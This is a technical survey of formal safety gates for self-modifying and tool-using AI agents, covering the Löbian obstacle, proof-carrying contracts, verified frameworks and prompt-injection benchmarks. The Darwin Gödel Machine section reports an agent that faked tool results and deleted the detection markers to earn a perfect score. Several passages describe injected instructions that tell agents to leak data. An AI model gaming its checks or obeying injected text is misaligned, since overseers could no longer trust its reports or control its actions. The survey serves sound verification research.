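Suppose an agent A performs an action b only if a theory T proves the statement safe(b). T includes ordinary arithmetic, so it can express statements about its own proofs, because each proof is a finite string that a number can encode. The notation □φ means "T proves φ".

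A is considering whether to build a faster agent B that follows the same rule. A can't list B's future actions, so it needs a general argument: B will do only what T proves safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe. For the second half, T has to prove, for every action b,

□safe(b) → safe(b).

Löb's theorem (1955) applies to statements of this form. For any sentence φ, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So if T could prove the principle that A needs, it would also prove safe(b) for every b, including wiping the disk, and a proof in T would not show that an action is safe.

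The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let U be T with the extra axiom ¬φ.

1. U proves ¬φ and □φ → φ, so it proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
2. If T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction, so U is consistent. U can carry out this reasoning itself.
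3. U therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.
4. Since adding ¬φ to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

Even if B is safe and T is sound, A cannot prove that B is safe by this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, which approve further agents in turn. The most straightforward formalisation of such agents runs into the obstacle.

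The Gödel machine has a similar problem. A rewrite that keeps a proof searcher is worth making only if later rewrites will be good. The natural reason to expect this is that the machine will have proved them good, but that reasoning assumes that whatever T proves is true, which T cannot prove.

### Ways round the obstacle

*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, considers an agent whose future versions are far more intelligent than it is. If A could work out everything such a successor would do, A would have little reason to build it. A therefore has to reason about B in general terms instead of proving each of B's actions safe in advance. Most of the proposed remedies change the theory A uses for this reasoning.

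One remedy is a descending chain of theories. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₅. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ includes axioms stating that T₄ is sound. But each successor uses a weaker theory than its parent, so even if the chain starts higher than T₅, it eventually reaches an agent that uses T₀ and can't approve a successor this way. Starting from T₅, this happens after five generations.

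Parametric polymorphism lets every generation keep the same theory. The theory contains a number κ whose value it never specifies. For each statement φ about κ, it has the axiom

(κ > 0 and □φ(κ)) → φ(κ − 1).

So if the theory proves something about κ, it permits the same conclusion about κ − 1. Now let "safe" mean "followed by κ steps without harm". If B acts only on proofs of this, A can infer that B's actions cause no harm for κ − 1 steps. Building B takes one harmless step, which completes the κ steps that A requires of any action. B can approve its own successor in the same way.

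The drawback is that the agents only prove safety for an unspecified finite number of steps. People outside the system can infer more, because the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, but no agent in the chain can prove this. Benja Fallenstein came up with the idea and later applied a version of it with Ramana Kumar in HOL, a proof assistant, in one of the papers covered by Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). An attempt to extend the method to infinite numbers, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, turned out to contain an error.

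*On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) describes theories with very weak arithmetic that can prove that some of their own proofs are reliable, namely proofs of a restricted kind whose conclusions have the form "some number has this property". But almost no weak theory can do the same for all statements of the form "every number has this property". Safety boundaries usually take this second form, as in "at every step n, the agent deletes nothing outside /scratch".

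Another option is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. A gate that used such results would have to accept a high probability of safety instead of a proof.

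### When the obstacle affects a token

Most successors do not need this kind of trust. If B has to submit its actions to the same gate as A, the checker checks each of B's proofs, so it doesn't matter who wrote them or why. The table shows what a gate could require for different changes.

| Change | What the gate could require | Does the Löbian obstacle arise? |
|---|---|---|
| New agent behind the same gate | A proof that the new agent cannot get round the gate | No |
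| Faster checker for the same logic | A proof that it accepts nothing the old checker would reject | No |
| Checker with additional axioms | A proof that the enlarged theory is sound, which the old theory cannot supply | Yes |
| Stricter specification | A proof that the old specification allows everything the new one allows | No |
| Looser specification | Approval from people, since the old specification gives no grounds for the change | No |
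| Agent outside the gate that relies on its own proofs | A proof that whatever it proves safe is safe | Yes |

The first row depends on what the proof has to cover. Starting B adds one more running program, and each of B's later actions needs its own token. People who trust the checker and the theory can then argue step by step that the system always stays within the boundary, and this argument does not have to be carried out inside the theory. If the designers instead required a single proof at launch that B will always stay within the boundary, A would have to reason about all the proofs that the gate will accept in future. Unless A could analyse B's behaviour directly, it would need the principle that Löb's theorem rules out.

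A faster checker for the same logic is harmless because it only requires a proof that the old checker accepts every string the new one accepts. The theory can prove this without asserting that its own theorems are true. A stricter specification for a machine such as a drone needs a second proof that a safe move still exists in every permitted state.

Delegation is harder to check when the remote agent acts outside the local gate. If the remote agent only returns information, such as a list of files to delete, the gate can check each deletion as usual. But if it makes payments from its own account, those payments don't pass through the gate. A then has to rely on the remote agent's proofs, and the obstacle returns even if both agents use the same theory.

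Limiting the length of proofs helps little, because Löb's theorem also has a version for bounded proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses it to analyse two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the other will cooperate. For large enough k, both programs find the proof and cooperate. Gates could approve each other's decisions in the same circular way. If two gates each release a joint payment on proof that the other will release it, both may release it without either having checked the payment itself.

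### Certifying systems that keep changing

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a self-modifying system will stay safe unless its behaviour has stopped changing. The paper represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). The change preserves the status quo if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every x whether the change preserves the status quo.

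That much is correct. Gumbau Mezquita then wrongly infers that even when we know that x is safe, no algorithm can determine whether Φ(x) will be. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ removes all its answers except the one for input 0. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary x is safe, but Φ(x) never is, so for any x that we know to be safe, an algorithm can output "not preserved".

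The inference does hold for some other changes. Let Φ(x) respond to any input by running x on 0, 1, 2 and so on until x outputs 1. Let x be Pérez-Acle's program q, which outputs 1 on input n if a program M has stopped within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Then x answers every input, but Φ(x) does so only if M eventually stops, so deciding whether Φ(x) always answers would mean solving the halting problem. A gate cannot correctly classify every such rewrite, but it can refuse those that come without a proof.

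A system can be certified even if it never stops changing. Suppose a clean-up agent adds one file in /scratch to its deletion list every day. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a single proof can cover all its versions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting Φ to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

The paper also rejects having one AI supervise another. It argues that an adequate supervisor would also be a general, self-modifying system that needs supervision, while a weaker one would see only part of the behaviour it should judge. Neither objection applies to a proof checker, because it is a fixed program and the proof it checks can cover every input. The paper's warning about timing is more useful for designers of gates. If a new version starts work before the check on it has finished, it acts unchecked in the meantime.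 Making it wait prevents this but interrupts the service.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate that decides whether to install an update. They prove that no gate can accept exactly the updates that are improvements. The proof relies on an update written to contradict the gate's verdict, which a cautious gate can simply reject. If running time is limited and the list of candidates is finite, a gate can find an improvement by trying every candidate, but only an improvement in the score it measures. This is more worrying for gates that rely on tests, because they also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

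### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the Gödel machine's requirement for proof because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, a new testing tool might improve a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

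It starts with one coding agent, which has a language model with fixed weights and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

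After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the changes in these 2025 experiments. Gains tapered off early when the original agent made all the modifications, and the system did worse without the archive. The improvements carried over when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the original scored 19.0% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

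In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from fabricating tool results. The language model sometimes wrote out a test run and its successful outcome without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code put special markers around genuine tool calls, and the scoring program looked for copies of the markers in the model's own text. After two modifications, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the scoring program could no longer detect fabricated results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agent, but it relied on evidence from code the agent could edit. A gate would have the same weakness if it relied on an agent for the facts about the files that agent asks to delete.

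The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model or the procedure for choosing which agents to modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of whole lines of descendants to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the more recent Hyperagents can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves. None of these systems requires a proof before a change takes effect.

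## Designs in which every action must carry a proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a system that requires a proof for every tool call an agent makes. The framework, PC2, adapts proof-carrying code to individual actions. Its gate, a program called the Airlock, runs a call only if the agent has proved that the call keeps to an agreed contract. In other designs, the developers prove once that the gate enforces its rules, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything.

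### States, tools and contracts

In PC2's running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300-euro fee, and it pays the fee to the agency once the agent proves it has obtained the bookings and the visa.

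A state s records the information the contract's rules depend on, such as the money committed so far, the bookings and the recipients of the passport. The constraint C(s) holds if s satisfies all the rules, and the states that satisfy C form the safety boundary. The agent may see only part of the state, and a function called View determines which part. In the travel contract, View hides the contents of the passport.

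Each tool has a set of possible inputs, a routine that does the work, and a transition model D, which is the tool's world model. D(i, s, s′) holds if, according to the model, the system could be in state s′ at some point during a call with input i that starts in state s. The model for sending a document, for example, must allow for the recipient having received it even when the tool reports an error. A model must also include changes the tool does not cause, such as a hotel cancelling a booking during the call. Leaving out a state that does occur is dangerous, as with the folder links in the deletion example, while including states that never occur only makes proofs harder to find.

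Some rules depend on a judgement that nobody can write as a formula. The parties appoint an "expert" for these rules and agree to treat its recorded answer as the truth. The expert can be a particular language model with a fixed prompt. A proof that a hotel has a rating of 8 therefore shows only that the expert gave it an 8. Guests may still dislike the hotel, and the hotel may have worded its description to get a good rating.

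### The proof obligation

When the agent requests a call, the Airlock works out the proof obligation itself. It first defines when a call with input i is admissible in a state s. Two conditions must hold:

- Enabledness: there is at least one s′ such that D(i, s, s′).
- Preservation: for every s′ such that D(i, s, s′), C(s′) holds.

If the agent has seen the view v, the obligation is:

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s), the call is admissible in s.

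A state is active while the contract is in force. Preservation means that the condition the deletion token had to prove holds at every moment during the call. The phrase "for every active state" covers what the agent cannot see.

Enabledness prevents an agent from proving that an action is safe merely because the model lists no outcomes for it. Suppose the model of a payment tool covers only positive amounts, so it lists no states that could follow a payment of −50 euros. Without enabledness, the agent could get this payment through because "every state that can follow is safe" is trivially true. Designers can also use enabledness to impose conditions on the use of a tool. The model of the tool that pays the agency lists possible outcomes only for states in which the trip is fully arranged, so the agent cannot prove that a claim made before then is admissible.

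### A payment from the budget

Suppose the agent has spent 900 of the 2,000 euros, and its payment tool may add fees of up to 5%. According to the model, a payment of x euros can bring the total to anything from 900 to 900 + 1.05x, so the agent has to prove

900 + 1.05x ≤ 2,000.

A payment of 1,000 euros can bring the total to at most 1,950, so the agent can prove that the payment is safe. A payment of 1,060 could bring it to 2,013, so no proof exists. The Airlock would refuse this payment even if the actual fee were 1%, which would bring the total to only about 1,971.

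Suppose there may also be a pending charge of up to 100 euros that the agent cannot see. The total could already be 1,000 euros, and the first payment, of 1,000, could raise it to 2,050, so that payment can no longer be proved safe. The largest amount the agent can pay falls from about 1,047 euros to about 952. If the agent has a tool for looking up pending charges and the bank reports one of 30 euros, the payment of 1,000 can raise the total to at most 1,980 and can be proved safe again.

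The agent can sometimes legitimately avoid a refusal. If there is no hidden charge, it could split the 1,060 euros into payments of 500 and 560. The first costs at most 525, so the agent can prove it is safe. If the fee turns out to be 2%, the total is 1,410, and the second payment can bring it to at most 1,998. The agent has paid the full amount with a valid proof each time. But if the first fee is the full 5%, the total is 1,425, and the second payment could again bring it to 2,013. The Airlock would block that payment and leave the bill half-paid, which the contract allows.

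### How the Airlock runs a call

The Airlock alternates between the agent's calls and a tool of its own, the control step, which the agent cannot call. The cycle works as follows:

1. The Airlock checks a certificate containing the evidence for the contract's assumptions. It then runs a control step, which starts the contract only if the system is in a suitable state, for example with the 300 euros already in the Airlock's keeping.
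2. The Airlock publishes a numbered view of the state.
3. The agent sends a request that names the tool, the input, the view it relied on and a number n, together with a proof.
4. The Airlock checks the proof and continues to run control steps in the meantime.
5. If the proof is valid, no other agent call has run since that view, and at most n control steps have passed, the Airlock runs the call once.
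6. After another control step, it reads the state and returns to step 2.

The control step handles cases where refusing every action is unsafe, as it would be for a drone in flight. Designers have to prove that, from any active state that obeys the rules, the control step keeps the system within them, whether by waiting, correcting something or closing the contract. Because the control step can start closing the contract while there is still time, PC2 can also enforce deadlines, which a monitor that only blocks actions cannot do. PC2 guarantees that closing begins by the deadline, but a bank may still fail to complete the refund.

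The state may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the agent proves a delayed obligation, which requires the call to be admissible in every active state the system could reach within n control steps. Suppose a tool pays the current price of a room, now 1,000 euros, and the price can rise by up to 10 euros during each control step but not during the payment. After four steps the price is at most 1,040 euros, and the total with the fee is at most 1,992 euros. After five steps the total could be 2,002.50 euros. The agent can prove the obligation for n = 4 but not for n = 5, so it has four control steps to find the proof and have it checked. If this takes longer, it has to start again from a new view.

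These rules serve the same purpose as the expiry time and one-time number in the deletion token. An accepted proof authorises a single call, and any other agent call made before that one forces the agent to start again. The expiry is measured in control steps instead of clock time, so the designers still need to bound how much can change during each step.

### What the theorems assume

PC2's first theorem is that C holds at every instant from the contract's start to its close, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof goes through the operations one by one. Each starts in a state that obeys the rules. The designers have already proved that control steps stay within the rules, and the accepted proof shows the same for each agent call.

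This concerns only the recorded state. To reach the world, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* introduces a relation that holds when a state is a valid description of the world, and a predicate Safe for the worlds in which the parties have the protection they want. The argument then depends mainly on three assumptions:

- Coverage: for every enabled call, the model includes every state that the real call can pass through.
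- Fidelity: if the state describes the world when an enabled call begins, it continues to do so throughout the call. The contract must also start in a state that describes the world.
- Adequacy: if a state obeys the rules and describes the world, the world is safe.

The full list has seven assumptions. The last column gives examples for the payment.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
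|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a false proof that 2,013 is at most 2,000 |
| Coverage | The models include every state that can occur | The bank adds 12%, so a payment of 1,000 brings the total to 2,020 |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts within its rules and control steps keep it there | A control step renews a subscription when the budget is nearly empty |
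| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | It checks a proof for 1,000 euros and pays 1,500 |
| Fidelity | The state remains a valid description of the world | The merchant takes another 80 euros that no record shows |
| Adequacy | Obeying the rules is enough for safety | The budget should include a deposit from another card, which the rules ignore |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the system only through the Airlock | The agent knows the card number and pays on the merchant's website |

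Isolation is the same thing as complete mediation. It also lets designers study each tool while no agent is running and apply the result to every agent. Without isolation, an agent could act on its own during a tool call, so the model of each tool would have to include whatever that agent might do.

Even adequacy depends on a formal predicate, Safe, that somebody has to write, and that person can leave out a requirement. For example, a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. An agent could then book the family a hotel for the wrong dates, and every proof would still be valid.

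A public repository contains the definitions in Lean 4, with machine-checked proofs of the results. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but not that a real bank keeps its charges to 5% or less. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* also leaves practical evaluation open, giving no figures on how often an agent would find its proofs in time or what resources they would require. It recommends that any evaluation count rejected calls as well as violations, so that a gate that refuses everything does not look like a success.

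### Who supplies the models

The agent has to find the proofs, but people must still supply and justify the tool models. PC2 proposes reusable modules for this. A payment module, for instance, would come with a routine, a model and a proof that the model is correct under stated conditions.

That proof can depend on the order of the routine's steps. A bank may charge an account as soon as it receives an instruction, before the sender gets any reply. The routine should therefore record each instruction in a protected register before sending it, and keep the entry even if the request times out. If nobody else can issue instructions or change the register, the register will contain every instruction the bank could act on. A contract can then bound the total charges by the sum of the instructions' limits, provided the bank respects those limits.

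A contract can combine the payment module with a hotel booking module without new proofs about either, if running one causes no changes that the other's model excludes. That condition has to be checked. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier payment while a booking call is running, so the payment module also has to describe what can happen while it isn't running.

Some assumptions will remain unproven. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests recording how the parties handle each one: a named party may take responsibility for it, tests or monitoring may reduce the risk, or the parties may accept the risk. The 5% limit on fees would naturally be the payment provider's responsibility. If fees exceeded the limit, the record would show whom to blame, but the family would still have lost the theorem's protection.

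### Proving the framework once

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes a single proof about the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps.

The proof has to hold for any model, so a "havoc oracle" stands in for the model. The oracle is a procedure that returns an action but has no body, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier has no information about which action the procedure will return, so it must consider every value the type allows. The proof therefore covers an aligned model, a hijacked one and a random number generator.

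For each action, the framework produces an event, which may be "no effect" if it rejects the action. The policy for PocketFlow allows the agent to read files only under a particular folder, to use only tools on a list, and to take no more than a fixed number of steps. To prove that the framework enforces this, Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of it. The abstract one is simple enough to prove safe directly, while the concrete one follows the framework's real control loop. A refinement proof connects them by showing three things:

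1. The two descriptions start in matching states.
2. Whenever the concrete description takes a step in response to an action, the abstract one can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching concrete step.

Any run of the concrete description then corresponds, step by step, to a run of the abstract one, which is known to be safe. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check the proof for each path through the agent's graph, and then compiled the verified code to Python. When a model outputs a request to read a file outside the permitted folder, the compiled code rejects it. This requires neither a proof from the model nor another run of Dafny.

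The strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the actions are. PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a framework with more would need more cases in its proof. They also point out that a general command line would defeat the guarantee. If "run a command" is a permitted tool, the proof shows that the agent used a permitted tool but does not restrict what the command does.

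The trusted base includes the policy, the link between modelled events and real effects, the code that converts the model's text into an action, and the Dafny verifier and compiler. Including the verifier and compiler makes this base far larger than it would be with a small proof checker. The proof covers only the modelled behaviour of the framework, so it does not rule out faults in the Python runtime or the operating system, or effects of running several processes at once. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox.

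Language models wrote much of the specification and proof, starting from a template, and in one case the proof did not cover the restriction that mattered. The second agent to be verified looks up documents, and it was supposed to read only those on a list. The template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the models could see the agent's code, they left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every tool call is on the list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and it did not limit which documents the agent could read. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automatic checks meant to catch bad specifications. When the models could not see the code, they recorded documents as if they were tool calls, so the rule did restrict them.

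### One monitor for many contracts

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, deal with agents that look for security holes in websites. A client may want such an agent to attack its own site vigorously, but the same attack on anyone else's site would be illegal. The operator therefore writes a contract, and a monitor checks five conditions before each action:

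- The target is within the agreed scope.
- The contract allows this type of action.
- The contract does not forbid it.
- The cost of the action, added to the costs of all earlier ones, is within the budget.
- Any data that the action is declared to disclose goes to a permitted recipient.

In their example, the agent may send up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD, which normally fetch information without changing anything. The monitor permits a request to api.example.com. The response redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, and the monitor blocks the second request because that address belongs to another domain. Later, a malicious page instructs the agent to send its findings to evil.com, and the monitor blocks that request too, without having to determine why the agent made it.

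The main theorem is that, for any finite list of proposed actions, the actions the monitor permits satisfy the contract. The proof is short because an empty record satisfies the contract, a blocked action adds nothing to the record, and a permitted action has just passed all five checks. Lean has checked the proof. It applies to every contract of this form, so an operator with a new client only has to write a new contract.

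The theorem, however, is about an abstract monitor. David and colleagues assume that the real monitor works correctly and observes every relevant action, whereas Moon and Varshney verify the code from which Dafny produces the running program. Observing every action can be hard, because a filter in the operating system's kernel can identify the destination of an encrypted connection but can't determine whether the request inside it is a GET. To enforce the contract in the example, the monitor has to read the request before it is encrypted, for instance in the browser or the tool itself.

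The description of each request is also coarse, giving the destination, port, type and size but not the page address or the content. Suppose a badly designed site deletes an account whenever somebody opens a certain page. The agent could delete accounts with ordinary GET requests, and the monitor would permit them. The theorem would still hold, because the contract does not mention accounts. PC2 would require a model of what each request can do to the site, so an accurate model would rule out such a proof. But the operator would have to know about the page to write that model, and could then equally well forbid the page in a more detailed contract.

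### Proof per action or proof of the policy

The table compares the three designs.

| | *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | Moon and Varshney | David and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before use | Justify the tool models and prove the control step safe | Prove that the framework enforces its policy | Write a contract and build a monitor that sees every action |
| Work for each action | The agent finds a proof and the Airlock checks it | The framework applies its policy | The monitor checks five conditions |
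| Actions admitted | Any that the agent can prove safe in time | Any that the policy permits | Any that meets the five conditions |
| Trusted base | Checker, Airlock, tool models, contract and isolation | Policy, link to real effects, input conversion, Dafny and its compiler | Monitor, its view of every action, and the contract |

In principle, PC2 admits the most calls. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* shows that any rule that safely admits calls based on the agent's view must imply the proof obligation. So for the same models and view, no safe gate could admit a call that the obligation excludes. The paper argues for individual proofs because a good general policy can be very hard to write. For a self-driving car, it is easy to state that a crash is unsafe, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to one.

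The split payment shows how a fixed policy can be stricter. Suppose an alignment contract has a budget of 2,000 euros and counts each payment at its highest possible cost. Adding 525 for the payment of 500 and 588 for the payment of 560 to the first 900 euros would bring the total to 2,013. The monitor would block the second payment even if the first fee had been only 2%, because recorded costs are never reduced.

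But correcting this bookkeeping fault doesn't require any proofs from the agent. An ordinary program could read the actual total from the account, add 1.05x and compare the result with 2,000. It would allow exactly the payments that the agent can prove safe. The travel example doesn't show an advantage either, because its sample proofs are one-line instructions that let Lean work out the answer automatically, and a gate could have done those calculations itself.

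Individual proofs are more useful for actions like the two-hundred-line clean-up script, which a fixed policy would probably have to ban or allow unchecked. But until agents can find such proofs often enough, PC2 may in practice allow fewer actions than a well-designed policy.

The choice also affects how the system can fail. If an agent cannot find a proof, PC2 loses useful work but stays safe. If the author of a policy overlooks a dangerous case, the gate will allow the dangerous action even though it enforces the policy perfectly. PC2 has a similar weakness in its models and contract, and requiring a new proof for each action does not help, because every proof relies on the same model.

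None of these designs examines the AI model or proves anything about its aims. Moon and Varshney present their guarantee as independent of alignment, and it does not cover truthfulness or deception. David and colleagues write that their framework "does not solve agent alignment", despite the name of their contracts.

PC2's sample session with the travel agent is another example. The agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because Belvedere has no rating. The agent asks the expert for one and gets a 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded answer. It then books Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a fake visa office, and the Airlock blocks this because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock blocks both actions without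 detecting the conflict of interest or recognizing that the email is malicious. If the expert had given Belvedere a 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission and still supplied a valid proof.

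## Experiments with formally checked agents

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a gate that requires a proof for every action, but does not report how well agents work under such a gate. Researchers who have tested formal checks on language-model agents have mostly built simpler systems, in which they write a policy in advance, sometimes prove facts about it, and have a program check each action against it. Their experiments show how many harmful actions a gate can stop and how much useful work it blocks, but provide much less evidence about whether agents could write the proofs.

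### Three systems from 2025

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule can check before a bank transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code, every hazardous action in ten categories of robot tasks, and every violation of traffic law in the driving scenarios tested. The checks took milliseconds.

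Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught only 71% of the hazards in the robot tasks and kept cars within the law in five of eight scenarios. AgentSpec also doesn't prove anything about its rules, so if the test for "family member" gives the wrong answer, the transfer goes ahead.

VeriGuard adds a proof. In the system that Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe, a language model turns a security request into a policy function p, written in Python, and a formal contract for it. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

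{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if C_pre holds when p starts, C_post holds when it ends. If the proof fails, the model revises the policy and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The finished function then checks each action the agent proposes.

In one of VeriGuard's test sets, an agent answers questions about intensive-care patients from ten databases, and each user may see only some of the data. The policy function's decision depends on which data a question requires, and in the experiments a language model supplied the function's inputs. If that model leaves out a forbidden database, the verified function allows the action because it correctly applies its rule to a false description.

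CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts how data can influence the agent. It derives the agent's steps from the user's request and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in an email cannot add a step.

### ActGov on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark for agents that handle office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. It tests them against prompt injection, in which some of the content that tools return contains an attacker's instructions. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The benchmark scores the two separately, so a defence that refuses every action does badly on the user's task.

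Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe each proposed action by a fixed set of records, such as whether the task permits this tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Each record has finitely many possible values. Before deployment, an automatic solver called Z3 searches for a combination of values r and a decision v such that

Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

Domain(r) means that r is a legal combination, and P(r, v) means that the policy gives decision v for r. A is a security requirement, for instance that injected content never triggers an outgoing message. If Z3 finds no legal r for which the policy's decision v violates A, the policy meets the requirement for every possible description of an action. ActGov then applies the policy without running the solver again. However, a language model still fills in some of the records, so ActGov shares VeriGuard's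 weakness.

The table gives the results for an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which agents must often follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Progent is an earlier system that limits which tools and arguments an agent may use.

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
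| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL, adapted | 20.4% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL, adapted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped the few attacks that would have succeeded, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 12 percentage points. Progent let a few attacks through and lowered the completion rate by about half as much. ActGov has a clear advantage only on AgentDyn. The drop in completed tasks also depends on the model. With Qwen3.6-flash, ActGov did not reduce the number of AgentDyn tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

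CaMeL scored the same on AgentDyn as an agent that never did anything would. However, Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to fit their tests, so this result is weak evidence of how the original version would perform. They left out VeriGuard because its code was not public.

GPT-5.5 wrote the policies over ten rounds, with people reviewing the results. It learned from half of each benchmark's attack cases, and the other half were used for testing. AgentDyn has only 60 user tasks, and every reported completion rate without attack corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 60, so the ordinary tasks in the test probably overlap with those used to write the policy.

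The policies blocked most of the work on unfamiliar tasks. The agent completed 10% of AgentDyn tasks with the policy written for AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks with the policy written for AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either test. Zhang and colleagues also had three models each write a policy without human review. The agent completed 53% of tasks under one of these policies and about 30% under each of the other two, while attacks succeeded in less than 1% of cases under all three. The attack success rate is therefore a poor way to tell a useful policy from one that blocks most of the work.

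### Checking recorded runs

Many safety rules depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the user approved a deletion. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote such rules in temporal logic, which can express the order and timing of events. One of them is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a)).

Here □ means "always" and ⧫ means "at this point or earlier", so the rule requires approval before any destructive action. Four similar rules cover payments, sharing data, switching off protections and changing device settings.

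Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through existing monitoring programs, rather than running agents themselves, and counted how often a rule raised an alarm. In the AgentDojo runs, which came from GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 recorded attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks in which ordinary-looking tool calls lead up to a harmful one.

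These results are poor because the records lack the history that the rules depend on. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The condition "approved" is therefore always false, so the rule flags every destructive action and works no better than a list of keywords. In the banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

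A better monitor would not have helped, since three monitoring programs, including one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks.

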